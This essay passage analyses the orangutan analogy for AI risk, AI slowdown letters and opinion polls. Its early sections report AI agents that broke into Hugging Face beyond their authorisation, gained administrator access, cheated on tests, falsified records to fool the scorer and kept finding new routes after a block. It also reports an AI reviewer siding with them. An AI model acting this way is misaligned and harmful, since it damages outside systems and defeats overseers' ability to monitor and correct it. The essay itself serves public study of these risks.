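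OpenAI gives more weight to the second motive, writing that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. The accounts differ mainly in emphasis, and the agents did not set out to harm Hugging Face in either one. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents knew that Hugging Face was off limits. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged this kind of limit and wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some objected to particular steps. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a data set, another said this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. No agent alerted a human, and a search of the records found only three to six that considered doing so.

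Much of this fits instrumental convergence, since access and information are useful for passing almost any test. But Russell's coffee robot protects itself so that it can finish its task, whereas some of these agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of success so that the others could learn something. Several thought they had already spoiled those chances, which made the sacrifice small, but at least one gave in to pressure with a large budget left. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and thinks they carried the habit into settings where it had provided no such tool.

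In his scenario, Karnofsky assumed without argument that a large population of AIs would work together. These agents worked together because training had made them helpful to each other, but they were trying to raise their test scores and had no plan to defeat humanity.

### Ten weeks of warnings

Agents had begun leaving each other notes during training in May, and by about 26 May an OpenAI team had seen some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity knocked the software service offline. OpenAI closed the hole the agents had used, wiped their messages and restarted the tests on 7 July. Less than a day later, agents were exchanging messages again by another route. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed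 several warnings or failed to act on them.

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later, when OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about its internal systems, where agents had by then also gained administrator access. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so while dealing with the intrusion, a detail that Willison (2026) calls his favourite in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI stopped the tests that day, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model.

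People did stop the agents, but they had some luck. A large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face shut the rest out. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect some outside process ended the runs. Nothing suggests that anyone did it to halt the attack.

### Too much to read

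After the incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of records from training and testing. It found that training had rewarded the kind of behaviour that led to the attack. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. Cheating of this kind and attempts to probe systems outside the task both became more common as training went on.

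OpenAI could discover this without interpreting the model's billions of numbers, because the agents had described what they were doing in words, often quite openly, and the company had kept the records. So the incident only partly supports the argument that trained systems are opaque. The more immediate difficulty was that there was too much text for people to read, and OpenAI's automated checks hadn't covered the right things.

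The outside investigators had the same difficulty. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credit from OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the records. It often adopted the point of view of the agents in them. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description. The first AI reviewer didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because the other agents had approved the step.

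About 7 per cent of the records also contained entries that agents had falsified while testing ways to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious falsifications, but they couldn't rule out more convincing ones, or that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them. This is a problem for any plan to control large numbers of AI systems by having other AI systems watch them.

### A bad set-up or a new kind of actor

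OpenAI gave the agents their final aim, which was to pass the test. The agents came up with the intermediate aims themselves, such as learning how the scorer worked, hiding evidence from it and getting into Hugging Face. One reading of these events is that the agents pursued aims nobody gave them, which no earlier technology has done, but this could apply only to the intermediate aims. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly supports this reading, describing actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

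The other reading is that OpenAI set up the test badly. It gave extremely persistent models impossible tasks, asked them to hack, switched off the safeguards and let them communicate through a shared service. OpenAI calls this a rare combination of circumstances. In later experiments, it found that the model's tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, which is good evidence that the set-up mattered. Even after such a reduction, a company that ran enough agents would still see some attempts.

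Similar behaviour has occurred elsewhere, so one unlucky test can't explain all of it. METR had counted 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. GPT-6 Astra also attacked targets without authorisation in simulated exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute.

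The two readings are compatible. The set-up explains how the agents got out and why they kept trying, but nobody at OpenAI planned the attack or chose its target.

### The Morris worm

Software had behaved in ways its author didn't intend long before this. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It had no instructions to delete or steal files. When it reached a computer, it checked whether a copy was already running there, so that copies wouldn't pile up. Administrators could have blocked it by faking a "yes", so Morris made it ignore one "yes" in seven.

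He badly underestimated how often the program would reach the same machine. If it reached a computer another 70 times, that computer would end up with about ten extra copies competing for processing time. Machines slowed down or stopped working across the country. The worm is usually estimated to have infected about 6,000 computers, or roughly a tenth of the internet, though nobody counted them properly. Programmers at several universities took the worm apart and circulated fixes within days.

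The worm supports the view that the Hugging Face incident had precedents. It broke into other people's computers, spread much further than its author intended and did wider damage than OpenAI's agents. It could also copy itself, whereas OpenAI had launched the agents and could end their runs. Someone who watched the worm spread would have had little reason to believe that software always stays under its maker's control.

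But every method the worm used was in the code that Morris released, so once administrators had closed those routes, it had no other way to spread. When OpenAI closed a route in early July, the agents found another. The programmers who analyzed the worm could also identify the exact rule that had caused the trouble. If Morris had changed one in seven to one in 7,000, 70 further visits would have left an average of 0.01 extra copies. OpenAI's research model has no such number to change, so the company has to retrain its models, restrict what they can reach and see whether they behave better.

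In 1991 an appeals court upheld Morris's conviction, ruling that his decision to enter other people's computers was enough, even if he never meant to cause the damage. Nobody at OpenAI had decided to enter Hugging Face's computers, which makes it harder to apply the old rule about who is to blame, although a company can still be negligent.

Software that finds a new way in when someone blocks the old one is therefore new, but human hackers have always done this, and companies know a good deal about defending against them. Most of the security lessons in OpenAI's report are familiar, such as giving each system only the access it needs and not relying on a single barrier. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend much the same. The incident counts against their remark that control isn't especially hard, since one of the world's leading AI companies failed at it for weeks. But it doesn't show that control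 is impossible, because OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier and didn't take them.

### Hugging Face as the bystander

Hugging Face's position was a little like the orangutans'. The agents broke in because the company seemed to have something they could use, not out of hostility, just as loggers wanted the timber in the orangutans' forest. The break-in gives some support to premise 4, that AI will act on aims of its own, at least for intermediate aims.

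The agents acted without permission, but they were far from dominant. Hugging Face could cancel the credentials, and OpenAI could shut down the tests and restrict access to the model. Even the agents' main aim depended on people, because they were trying to get a good mark on a test that people had set, and they misunderstood how the test worked. They were skilled and numerous, but nothing they did required abilities far beyond those of human hackers, so the incident is no evidence for premise 3.

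It also leaves open what would happen if agents like these could keep running on computers that OpenAI didn't control. Hugging Face could still have locked them out of its own systems, but OpenAI could not have stopped them by ending a test.

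## The open letters of 2023 to 2026: the analogy as a reason to hurry, and as a reason not to

Two weeks after Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down. Others had been calling for stronger measures since March 2023. Their reasons have changed since then, and few have relied on the comparison with apes.

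### The pause letter of March 2023

Aaronson was answering a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about dangerous technologies. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They included Musk, Russell, Bengio and Harari, as well as the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for criticising language models. Aaronson remarked that many of them probably agreed about little else.

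Some of the reasons given in "Pause Giant AI Experiments", such as propaganda and lost jobs, would also have applied to earlier technologies. But the letter also asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which is the second species argument. It put AI in a small class of exceptions by pointing out that society had already paused other potentially catastrophic technologies, including human cloning. This differs from the answer Aaronson wrote for the Orthodox to the question about the printing press, which put AI in a class of its own.

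The choice of six months puzzled Aaronson until a friend who had signed the letter explained it. Academics had written papers on the safety of ChatGPT, but OpenAI made them obsolete a few months later by releasing GPT-4. The academics were now writing about GPT-4 and expected the same to happen. Aaronson joked that six months might not save civilisation but was just long enough to get papers into conferences. The friend still had a serious point, because safety research is much less useful if the systems it describes are always out of date.

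Henry Kautz, a computer scientist who commented on Aaronson's post, thought the signatories were taking a dangerous risk. He expected a government moratorium to grow into years of lost funding for AI research in the United States and Europe while China continued its work. No leading company paused, so his prediction went untested. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The alarm had some effect on governments. In October President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and in November twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in England. President Trump revoked Biden's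 order in January 2025.

### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute's next major statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon signed it, and more than 100,000 members of the public eventually did too.

This appeal comes closest of all to the orangutan analogy. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and lists disempowerment, loss of control and extinction among the concerns. It also separates superintelligence from AI tools, which it says could bring health and prosperity. The signatories therefore only had to argue that one future kind of AI differs from the printing press, not that AI in general does.

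But a ban defined by the size of the gap is hard to enforce in time. A company can reach superintelligence through a series of models that each look like a modest improvement, and nobody knows how to predict which training run will produce it.

No government adopted the ban, but in September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause other advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

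### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

The employees' statement of 28 July 2026, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asked for much less. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then improve too quickly for people to understand or control the results. No company or country wanted to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

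Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Early counts in Mowshowitz's post, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, put the share of employees who had signed at 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google. Signatories were a small minority at all three companies, but they included many senior people.

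The stated reason is that AI, unlike nuclear weapons and engineered bacteria, plays a growing part in designing its successors. This is narrower than either the ape comparison or the claim that AI differs in kind, and it leaves open what those successors would do to us.

Individual signatories filled that gap in very different ways. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved 70 of their comments in *Pacing the Frontier*. Laura Weidinger of Google compared AI to electricity and wanted people to be deliberate about how they introduced it. Ullas Gargi of Meta cited the treaty that protected the ozone layer as a model. Michael Tontchev, also of Meta, compared a conflict with a superintelligence to playing chess against one, where no sudden insight would save you. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic thought it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control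 them. Only the last two views resemble the orangutan analogy. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology could have signed for Weidinger's reason.

Nate Soares, president of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the statement gave up too much to achieve this breadth. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he objected to the opening line, which says that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this is not guaranteed. He wrote that experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation either at 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent, and that if engineers disagreed like this about whether a bridge would collapse, they would close it. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's escaped agents or the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because it let people sign without agreeing on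 the danger. He is probably right that this helps collect signatures, but a government that wanted to act on the statement would have to decide which danger to address, since rules against escaped agents are very different from rules against superintelligence.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, divided the statement into three claims that people could check separately: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that an option to slow it down is a good response. These claims, unlike the five premises of the orangutan argument, don't require a view on how intelligent AI will eventually become.

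The Hugging Face break-in had become public shortly before the statement. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. Fortune (2026) reports that, partly in response to the statement, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated such incidents, but that both were also said to be working on more powerful models.

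### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September Amodei went further than the statement he had signed and called for an immediate slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a devoted collective. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

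Neither reason depends on AI surpassing humans as far as humans surpass apes, and Amodei doesn't treat AI as the first technology of its kind. He hopes it will be "the latest in a long line of technological miracles", and writes that, like many earlier technologies, it brings risks. He thinks these risks are serious because AI is so powerful.

Amodei proposed three steps. Every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted to keep advanced chips from China, so that a slowdown would not let China overtake the United States.

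Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, but the US and Chinese governments, which mattered most, did not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, a charge that Amodei's position on chips made easy to bring.

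Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked why the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. State legislators were already asking for more oversight. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), published nine days before the essay, called the recent hacking by AI agents a warning shot.

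Later that month the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they go further. Amodei still considers a full stop impossible and undesirable, but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

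Anthropic also took some of these steps voluntarily. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers had been working inside the company since mid-October, and that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, until January 2027. The company would also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it in research to make future models more capable.

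The critics thought 14 days far too short. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to advice to slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the 50 to 85. He supposes that six more generations of models might follow once AI improves itself. In that case, the waits would add up to:

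- 6 × 14 = 84 days under Anthropic's own rule
- 6 × 60 to 6 × 90 = 360 to 540 days under the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for the law

Even these totals overstate the delay, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Investors don't seem to have expected a large sacrifice either. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news.

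Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI liked the essay but doubted that Anthropic meant it. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, he said the only federal bill the company had supported would have done none of the sensible things the essay proposes. That bill would also have overridden some state laws. A law like the one Amodei proposes may be more likely to pass in the new Congress, where Democrats have a majority, but Punto Informatico notes that Trump could still veto it.

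### Acting before there is proof

Most of these appeals don't mention apes, but the orangutan analogy gives a reason for urgency that they all need to some extent. Orangutans can't undo humans' power over them on their own. If AI gained that kind of power over us, we couldn't respond as people did to unsafe cars, by noticing the deaths and then changing the rules. We would have to act before there was a case to prove the danger.

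A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Let D be the cost of waiting another year, r the amount by which that year reduces the chance of a loss of control, and L the cost of the loss. Waiting is worthwhile if:

r × L > D

If we measure D and L in years of AI's benefits, D is 1. If each year of lost control does as much harm as a year of AI does good, L is the number of years the loss lasts. If people could regain control after 5 years, waiting would have to reduce the risk by more than 20 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the loss lasted 1,000 years, any reduction of more than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough.

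This reasoning doesn't justify endless delay, even if L is just as large next year. However large L is, another year of delay is worthwhile only if r is above zero. Waiting doesn't reduce the risk if nobody learns anything useful in that time, and it increases the risk if a more reckless rival takes the lead.

This is why Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 but a slowdown makes sense now. In his view, the models of 2023 could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone, so using them to study those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He has a point about experiments, though governments could have used a pause in 2023 to write laws and train inspectors. His conclusion also suits his interests as the head of an AI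 company, because it puts the right time to slow down after his company had taken the lead.

The harm from delay, D, also includes irreversible losses. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and a slowdown would mean more deaths like his if AI can speed up medical progress. Those deaths would not make all of humanity powerless, but they are a reason to ask what would end a delay.

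| Proposal | What would let development go ahead |
|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Safety protocols, checked by outside experts, that make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely, and strong public support |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Comprehensive federal rules for advanced AI; nothing for superintelligence |
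| Amodei's second essay, November 2026 | The end of a waiting period, and meeting safety thresholds |

The 2025 statement's first condition could take decades to meet if experts disagree as widely as Soares says. That would not trouble someone who shares his view of the danger, but the people least worried about AI would see the statement as a permanent ban. Amodei's waiting period has the opposite fault, because it ends whether or not anyone has learned anything, so his proposal depends mainly on who sets the safety thresholds and how strictly.

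Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without letting China win. Lifland accepts that this could mean restarting while superintelligence was still unsafe, because he thinks a pause by one country would only be useful for a short time.

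### If the gap is that large, why bother?

The analogy can also discourage people from working on safety. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Aaronson discussed a sudden jump to a being as far beyond us as we are beyond orangutans. If we had as little hope of directing it as orangutans have of directing us, he said, then "you've basically just baked into your starting postulates the futility of the exercise". This had kept him away from AI safety for years. He thought science needs either a clear mathematical theory or experiments, so that researchers can find their mistakes by some means other than their own reasoning, and reasoning about an arbitrarily powerful mind offered neither.

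Language models changed Aaronson's mind because researchers could now test safety methods on real systems. He noted that he and Yudkowsky had swapped places. Yudkowsky had spent decades urging people to work on the problem and now thought humanity was doomed, while Aaronson had just decided it was a good time to start. Filan objected that Yudkowsky still wanted people to try. Aaronson agreed, but thought that many people who heard such a gloomy message would give up.

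Aaronson also thought the sudden step was unlikely. He expected AI to learn to deceive gradually, as it had learned mathematics, so that people would see bad attempts before good ones. Someone had asked GPT for a sorting program that treated the number five differently in a way nobody inspecting the code would notice. It wrote a condition called "not five" that was true when the number was five. Aaronson judged it about as skilled at deceit as a preschool child.

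This forecast has done well so far. The falsified records that investigators found after the Hugging Face break-in were easy to spot, but OpenAI had already failed to act on weeks of warnings. Gradual progress lets people learn from small failures only if they examine them. Gradual progress is also less reassuring if AI research speeds up, because the time between clumsy and skilful deception could become very short.

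Soares also considers human security measures futile once AI is rapidly improving itself, but he concludes that people should prevent AI from reaching that point. This is consistent, because people can still decide not to build a superintelligence, whereas orangutans had no say in whether humans would evolve. The argument from hopelessness therefore counts against putting all our effort into controlling a vastly superior AI, but not against preventing one from being built. It becomes a reason to do nothing only if prevention also looks hopeless, as it easily can to someone who has read Trump's and China's replies to Amodei.

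### Waiting for a tragedy

The analogy can also make the danger seem remote. GPT-4 was plainly not as far beyond people as people are beyond orangutans, and neither were the agents of July 2026. Someone who worries only about a gap that large would not worry about these systems. Yet the botnet Amodei fears would need only a more capable version of those agents, and it could do enormous damage even if people kept control of the future.

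Aaronson set a lower threshold for supporting a pause, one major tragedy. His commenter Alexis Hunt thought this was the wrong thing to look for, because she expected AI to cause few tragedies that anyone could clearly blame on it but many "statistics", such as unfair hiring decisions, which would do more harm in total. The threshold also has a problem if the Orthodox are right, since the first tragedy might be irreversible. It is still a better test than waiting for a superintelligence. The Hugging Face break-in did not meet it, because nobody was hurt.

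Aaronson supported regulation without waiting for a tragedy. In September 2024, after his leave at OpenAI had ended, he strongly supported SB 1047 on his blog. OpenAI opposed the California bill, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to publish safety plans and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that month. The bill would not have paused AI development, so Aaronson's support for it still fell far short of the Orthodox position.

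### People who welcome a successor

A few people accept that AI will overtake us and don't think anyone should prevent it. The best known is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, the method of training systems by reward. In a talk recorded for a conference in Shanghai in 2023, he argued that people should prepare for the succession from humanity to AI and not fear it. He explained why he thinks it inevitable in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

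1. No government or organisation can decide for humanity as a whole.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The fourth step is the same lesson that others draw from the apes, and it faces the same objections. Leopards kill chimpanzees despite being less intelligent, and humans needed culture and numbers as well as brains. The first step is true today, but the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were trying to change that, and nuclear treaties show that countries can sometimes agree to limit what they build. Even if all four steps were right, they would show only that succession will happen, not that it would be good.

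Sutton argues that we should welcome it because we could regard AI systems as our offspring and be proud of them. Moravec similarly called such machines "mind children" in 1988. But proud parents generally expect to keep living in their own homes. Most also have some influence over what their children care about, and nobody yet knows how to give an AI good values reliably. The orangutans' history is also discouraging, because human achievements in science and music have not helped the orangutans that lost their forest.

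Daniel Faggella, who writes about what should come after humanity, shares Sutton's goal but is much more selective. He wants a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and so morally valuable that people would be glad to let it decide the future of life. He has his own reason to fear a race, because companies in a hurry are unlikely to check whether what they build has any moral value. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Faggella supported "Pacing the Frontier" as a middle way between international tyranny and hurling "uncontrollable AGI into the world in all directions".

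## The AI Impacts poll: whether the analogy persuades

People who want to slow AI development need public support, but few of their open letters compared humans with apes. Polls by Katja Grace and Nathan Young, who wrote AI Impacts' pages on arguments about AI risk, give some idea of whether the comparison would have helped.

### An orangutan with a stick

In August 2024 Grace and Young published AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which sets out each argument in a few lines. Their version of the second species argument attributes human dominance to superior "cognitive and coordination abilities", while an older AI Impacts page mentioned only cognition. Adding coordination partly answers the objection that humans owe their power to culture, because people have to work together to build up knowledge and tools.

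Grace and Young also list a counterargument from politics. Powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonised countries eventually became independent. This is a good reply to anyone who infers extinction from a gap in power. It is less reassuring about permanent loss of control, because colonised people had the same mental abilities as their rulers and could adopt the rulers' weapons and methods.

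AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, the wiki page behind the post, illustrates the argument with a picture of an orangutan using a stick to get at some juice. The caption contrasts the stick with the tools, structures and coordinated behaviour that humans use to control the orangutan, followed by the question, "Should orangutans have felt safe inventing humans, if they had had the choice?" In this hypothetical, orangutans have the choice about humans that people have about AI.

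### Eleven arguments, one of them about music

Grace and Young wondered whether the arguments they found least convincing would also fail to convince the public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes their four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or to leave humanity "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. Ten of the arguments were about AI risk. The eleventh was a control. Grace and Young introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

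In the main poll, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate of the chance of extinction, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent did not change it. Excluding the control, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 per cent. Before reading anything, people gave an average of 24 per cent and a median of 11 per cent. One reader doubted that people had answered sincerely, arguing that the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction.

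The way people entered their answers also affected the results. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25 per cent. People with buttons gave much lower initial estimates, perhaps because the buttons for "less than 1 per cent" and "1–5 per cent" made low answers seem normal. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, and Grace suspects that many couldn't find their first number again. If so, some of the 35 per cent whose answers moved had not changed their minds.

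Ranked by how far they raised people's estimates, the arguments fell roughly into three groups:

| Place | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Top three | People with conflicting values gain great power; AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies; events move too fast for people to respond |
| Middle three | Second species; capable AI agents with bad goals; people hand decisions to more competent AI |
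| Bottom five | Nobody understands how AI works; AI will have large impacts; AI intensifies competition; music (the control); expert opinion (last) |

Grace and Young point out that the top three are about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, while the middle three are about dangerous new agents. The poll was too small to establish from this that people worry more about what other people will do with AI than about a successor species, though that would be an interesting result for the orangutan analogy.

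### About 45 readers each

If Grace and Young divided the main poll evenly, each argument had 500 ÷ 11, or about 45, readers. An argument with average results would have led nine of them to raise their estimate and seven to lower it. Subtracting the share who moved down from the share who moved up gives a net rise of 5 percentage points, and the usual 95 per cent margin of error for n people is:

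1.96 × √((0.20 + 0.15 − 0.05²) ÷ n)

For 45 people, the margin is about 17 points, so an average argument could have scored anywhere from −12 to +22 by chance. For the difference between two arguments, the margin is about 24 points. For all 500 people, it is about 5 points, so it isn't certain that the arguments raised people's estimates overall.

We can therefore learn very little from the second species argument's place in the middle, since it could be among the most persuasive of the eleven or among the least. Pooling the three arguments in each group would give about 136 readers per group and a margin of 14 points for the difference, but that comparison would be unfair because Grace and Young noticed the groups only after seeing the results.

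The effect of counterarguments was much clearer, even though fewer people took part. When Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. The share who lowered their estimate was 35 percentage points larger than the share who raised it, with a margin of error of about 24 points. In the two rounds without counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The change is unlikely to be due to chance, but the people who saw counterarguments took part in different rounds from those who didn't, so the groups might have differed in other ways.

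A reader of the poll called the reversal embarrassing for humans and suggested printing a response under each counterargument. But people can reasonably become less worried after reading an argument for danger. If they vaguely assumed that experts had an overwhelming case, they learn from a short argument with three plausible objections that the case is weaker than they thought.

### What people meant by "compelling"

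The music argument ranked third from the bottom for raising people's estimates but third from the top for being compelling. Grace took this as evidence against the idea that people can tell a real argument from noise. A LessWrong forum commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* gave the simpler explanation that the text made a good case that AI would contribute to music, and the question had not asked whether it made a good case for human extinction. Every argument averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5, so the ratings are a poor guide even to what people found persuasive, let alone to which arguments are sound.

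The expert opinion argument has a similar problem. Respondents read that experts often give substantial odds of catastrophe, "e.g. 5%". The median person had started at 11 per cent, so most people learned that the experts were less worried than they were, and it made sense for them to lower their estimate. The argument may have persuaded people, but in the opposite direction from the one Grace and Young expected. Readers who voted on the LessWrong copy of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* also put expert opinion last, for a different reason. One of them wrote that experts' opinions aren't what makes AI dangerous, and that the experts themselves must have had some other argument.

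Even an accurate poll couldn't show whether the second species argument is sound, because rereading the argument won't change the views of people who already accept it, and faulty reasoning may persuade people who have never thought about AI.

### Orangutans or chimpanzees

One writer on explaining AI risk to the public objected that the orangutan caption was very strange English, since ordinary people don't talk about controlling juice, and that it isn't obvious why the orangutan's use of a tool matters. The writer also found the question about inventing humans needlessly abstract. The writer proposed using chimpanzees instead, because they are more familiar and more closely related to us, explaining that humans dominate them because of intelligence, and ending by asking whether chimpanzees are better off because a more intelligent species exists.

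The writer's readers disagreed about this. One preferred the original question because it leads directly to the thought that we may be inventing something as powerful relative to us as we are to chimpanzees. Another expected people who aren't used to thought experiments to reply that orangutans can't invent anything. A third agreed that the question was silly, but his reason was that orangutans didn't invent humans. He thought human evolution provides essentially no evidence about AI, whichever ape the question uses. A fourth suggested Russell's passage about gorillas because it sounds like a person talking.

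The rewrite is easier to read, but it also changes the question. Whether chimpanzees are better off depends on what happened to them, and the answer is fairly clear. Asking whether they should have felt safe involves a decision under uncertainty, which is closer to the one people face with AI. The third reader's objection applies to both versions, and rewording can't answer it, because it is about whether the analogy is sound.

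Nobody in the dispute had tested either version. The poll doesn't settle the question, since Grace and Young's account of what people read mentions the arguments and counterarguments but not the pictures. A fair test would show each person one version, chosen at random. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference in net movement, it would need about 550 people for each version, so more than twice as many as the whole main poll.

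### Experts who read Russell and Joy

People who know more about AI might respond to arguments differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academic researchers. Each was randomly assigned one of four short readings:

- an excerpt from Russell on why alignment is difficult
- an excerpt from Joy's essay on self-replicating technologies
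- a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee
- a *Wired* news story about preventing misuse of AI, which served as the control

The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing of the four. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so a moderate difference between the texts could easily have gone unnoticed. About one in ten of the people Field emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

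Russell's good rating need not conflict with the failure of expert opinion in the AI Impacts poll. Field's participants read an expert's argument, whereas the Americans in the poll read only a statement that experts were worried and a number lower than most of their own.

Field also found that the experts' opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, thought it could always be switched off and considered catastrophic risks overstated. Others saw future AI as an agent, more like a species than like other software, and expected it to develop drives such as self-preservation. The word "species" in the second species argument presupposes the agent view, so people who see AI as a tool are likely to reject the argument there, before considering how intelligent AI will be.

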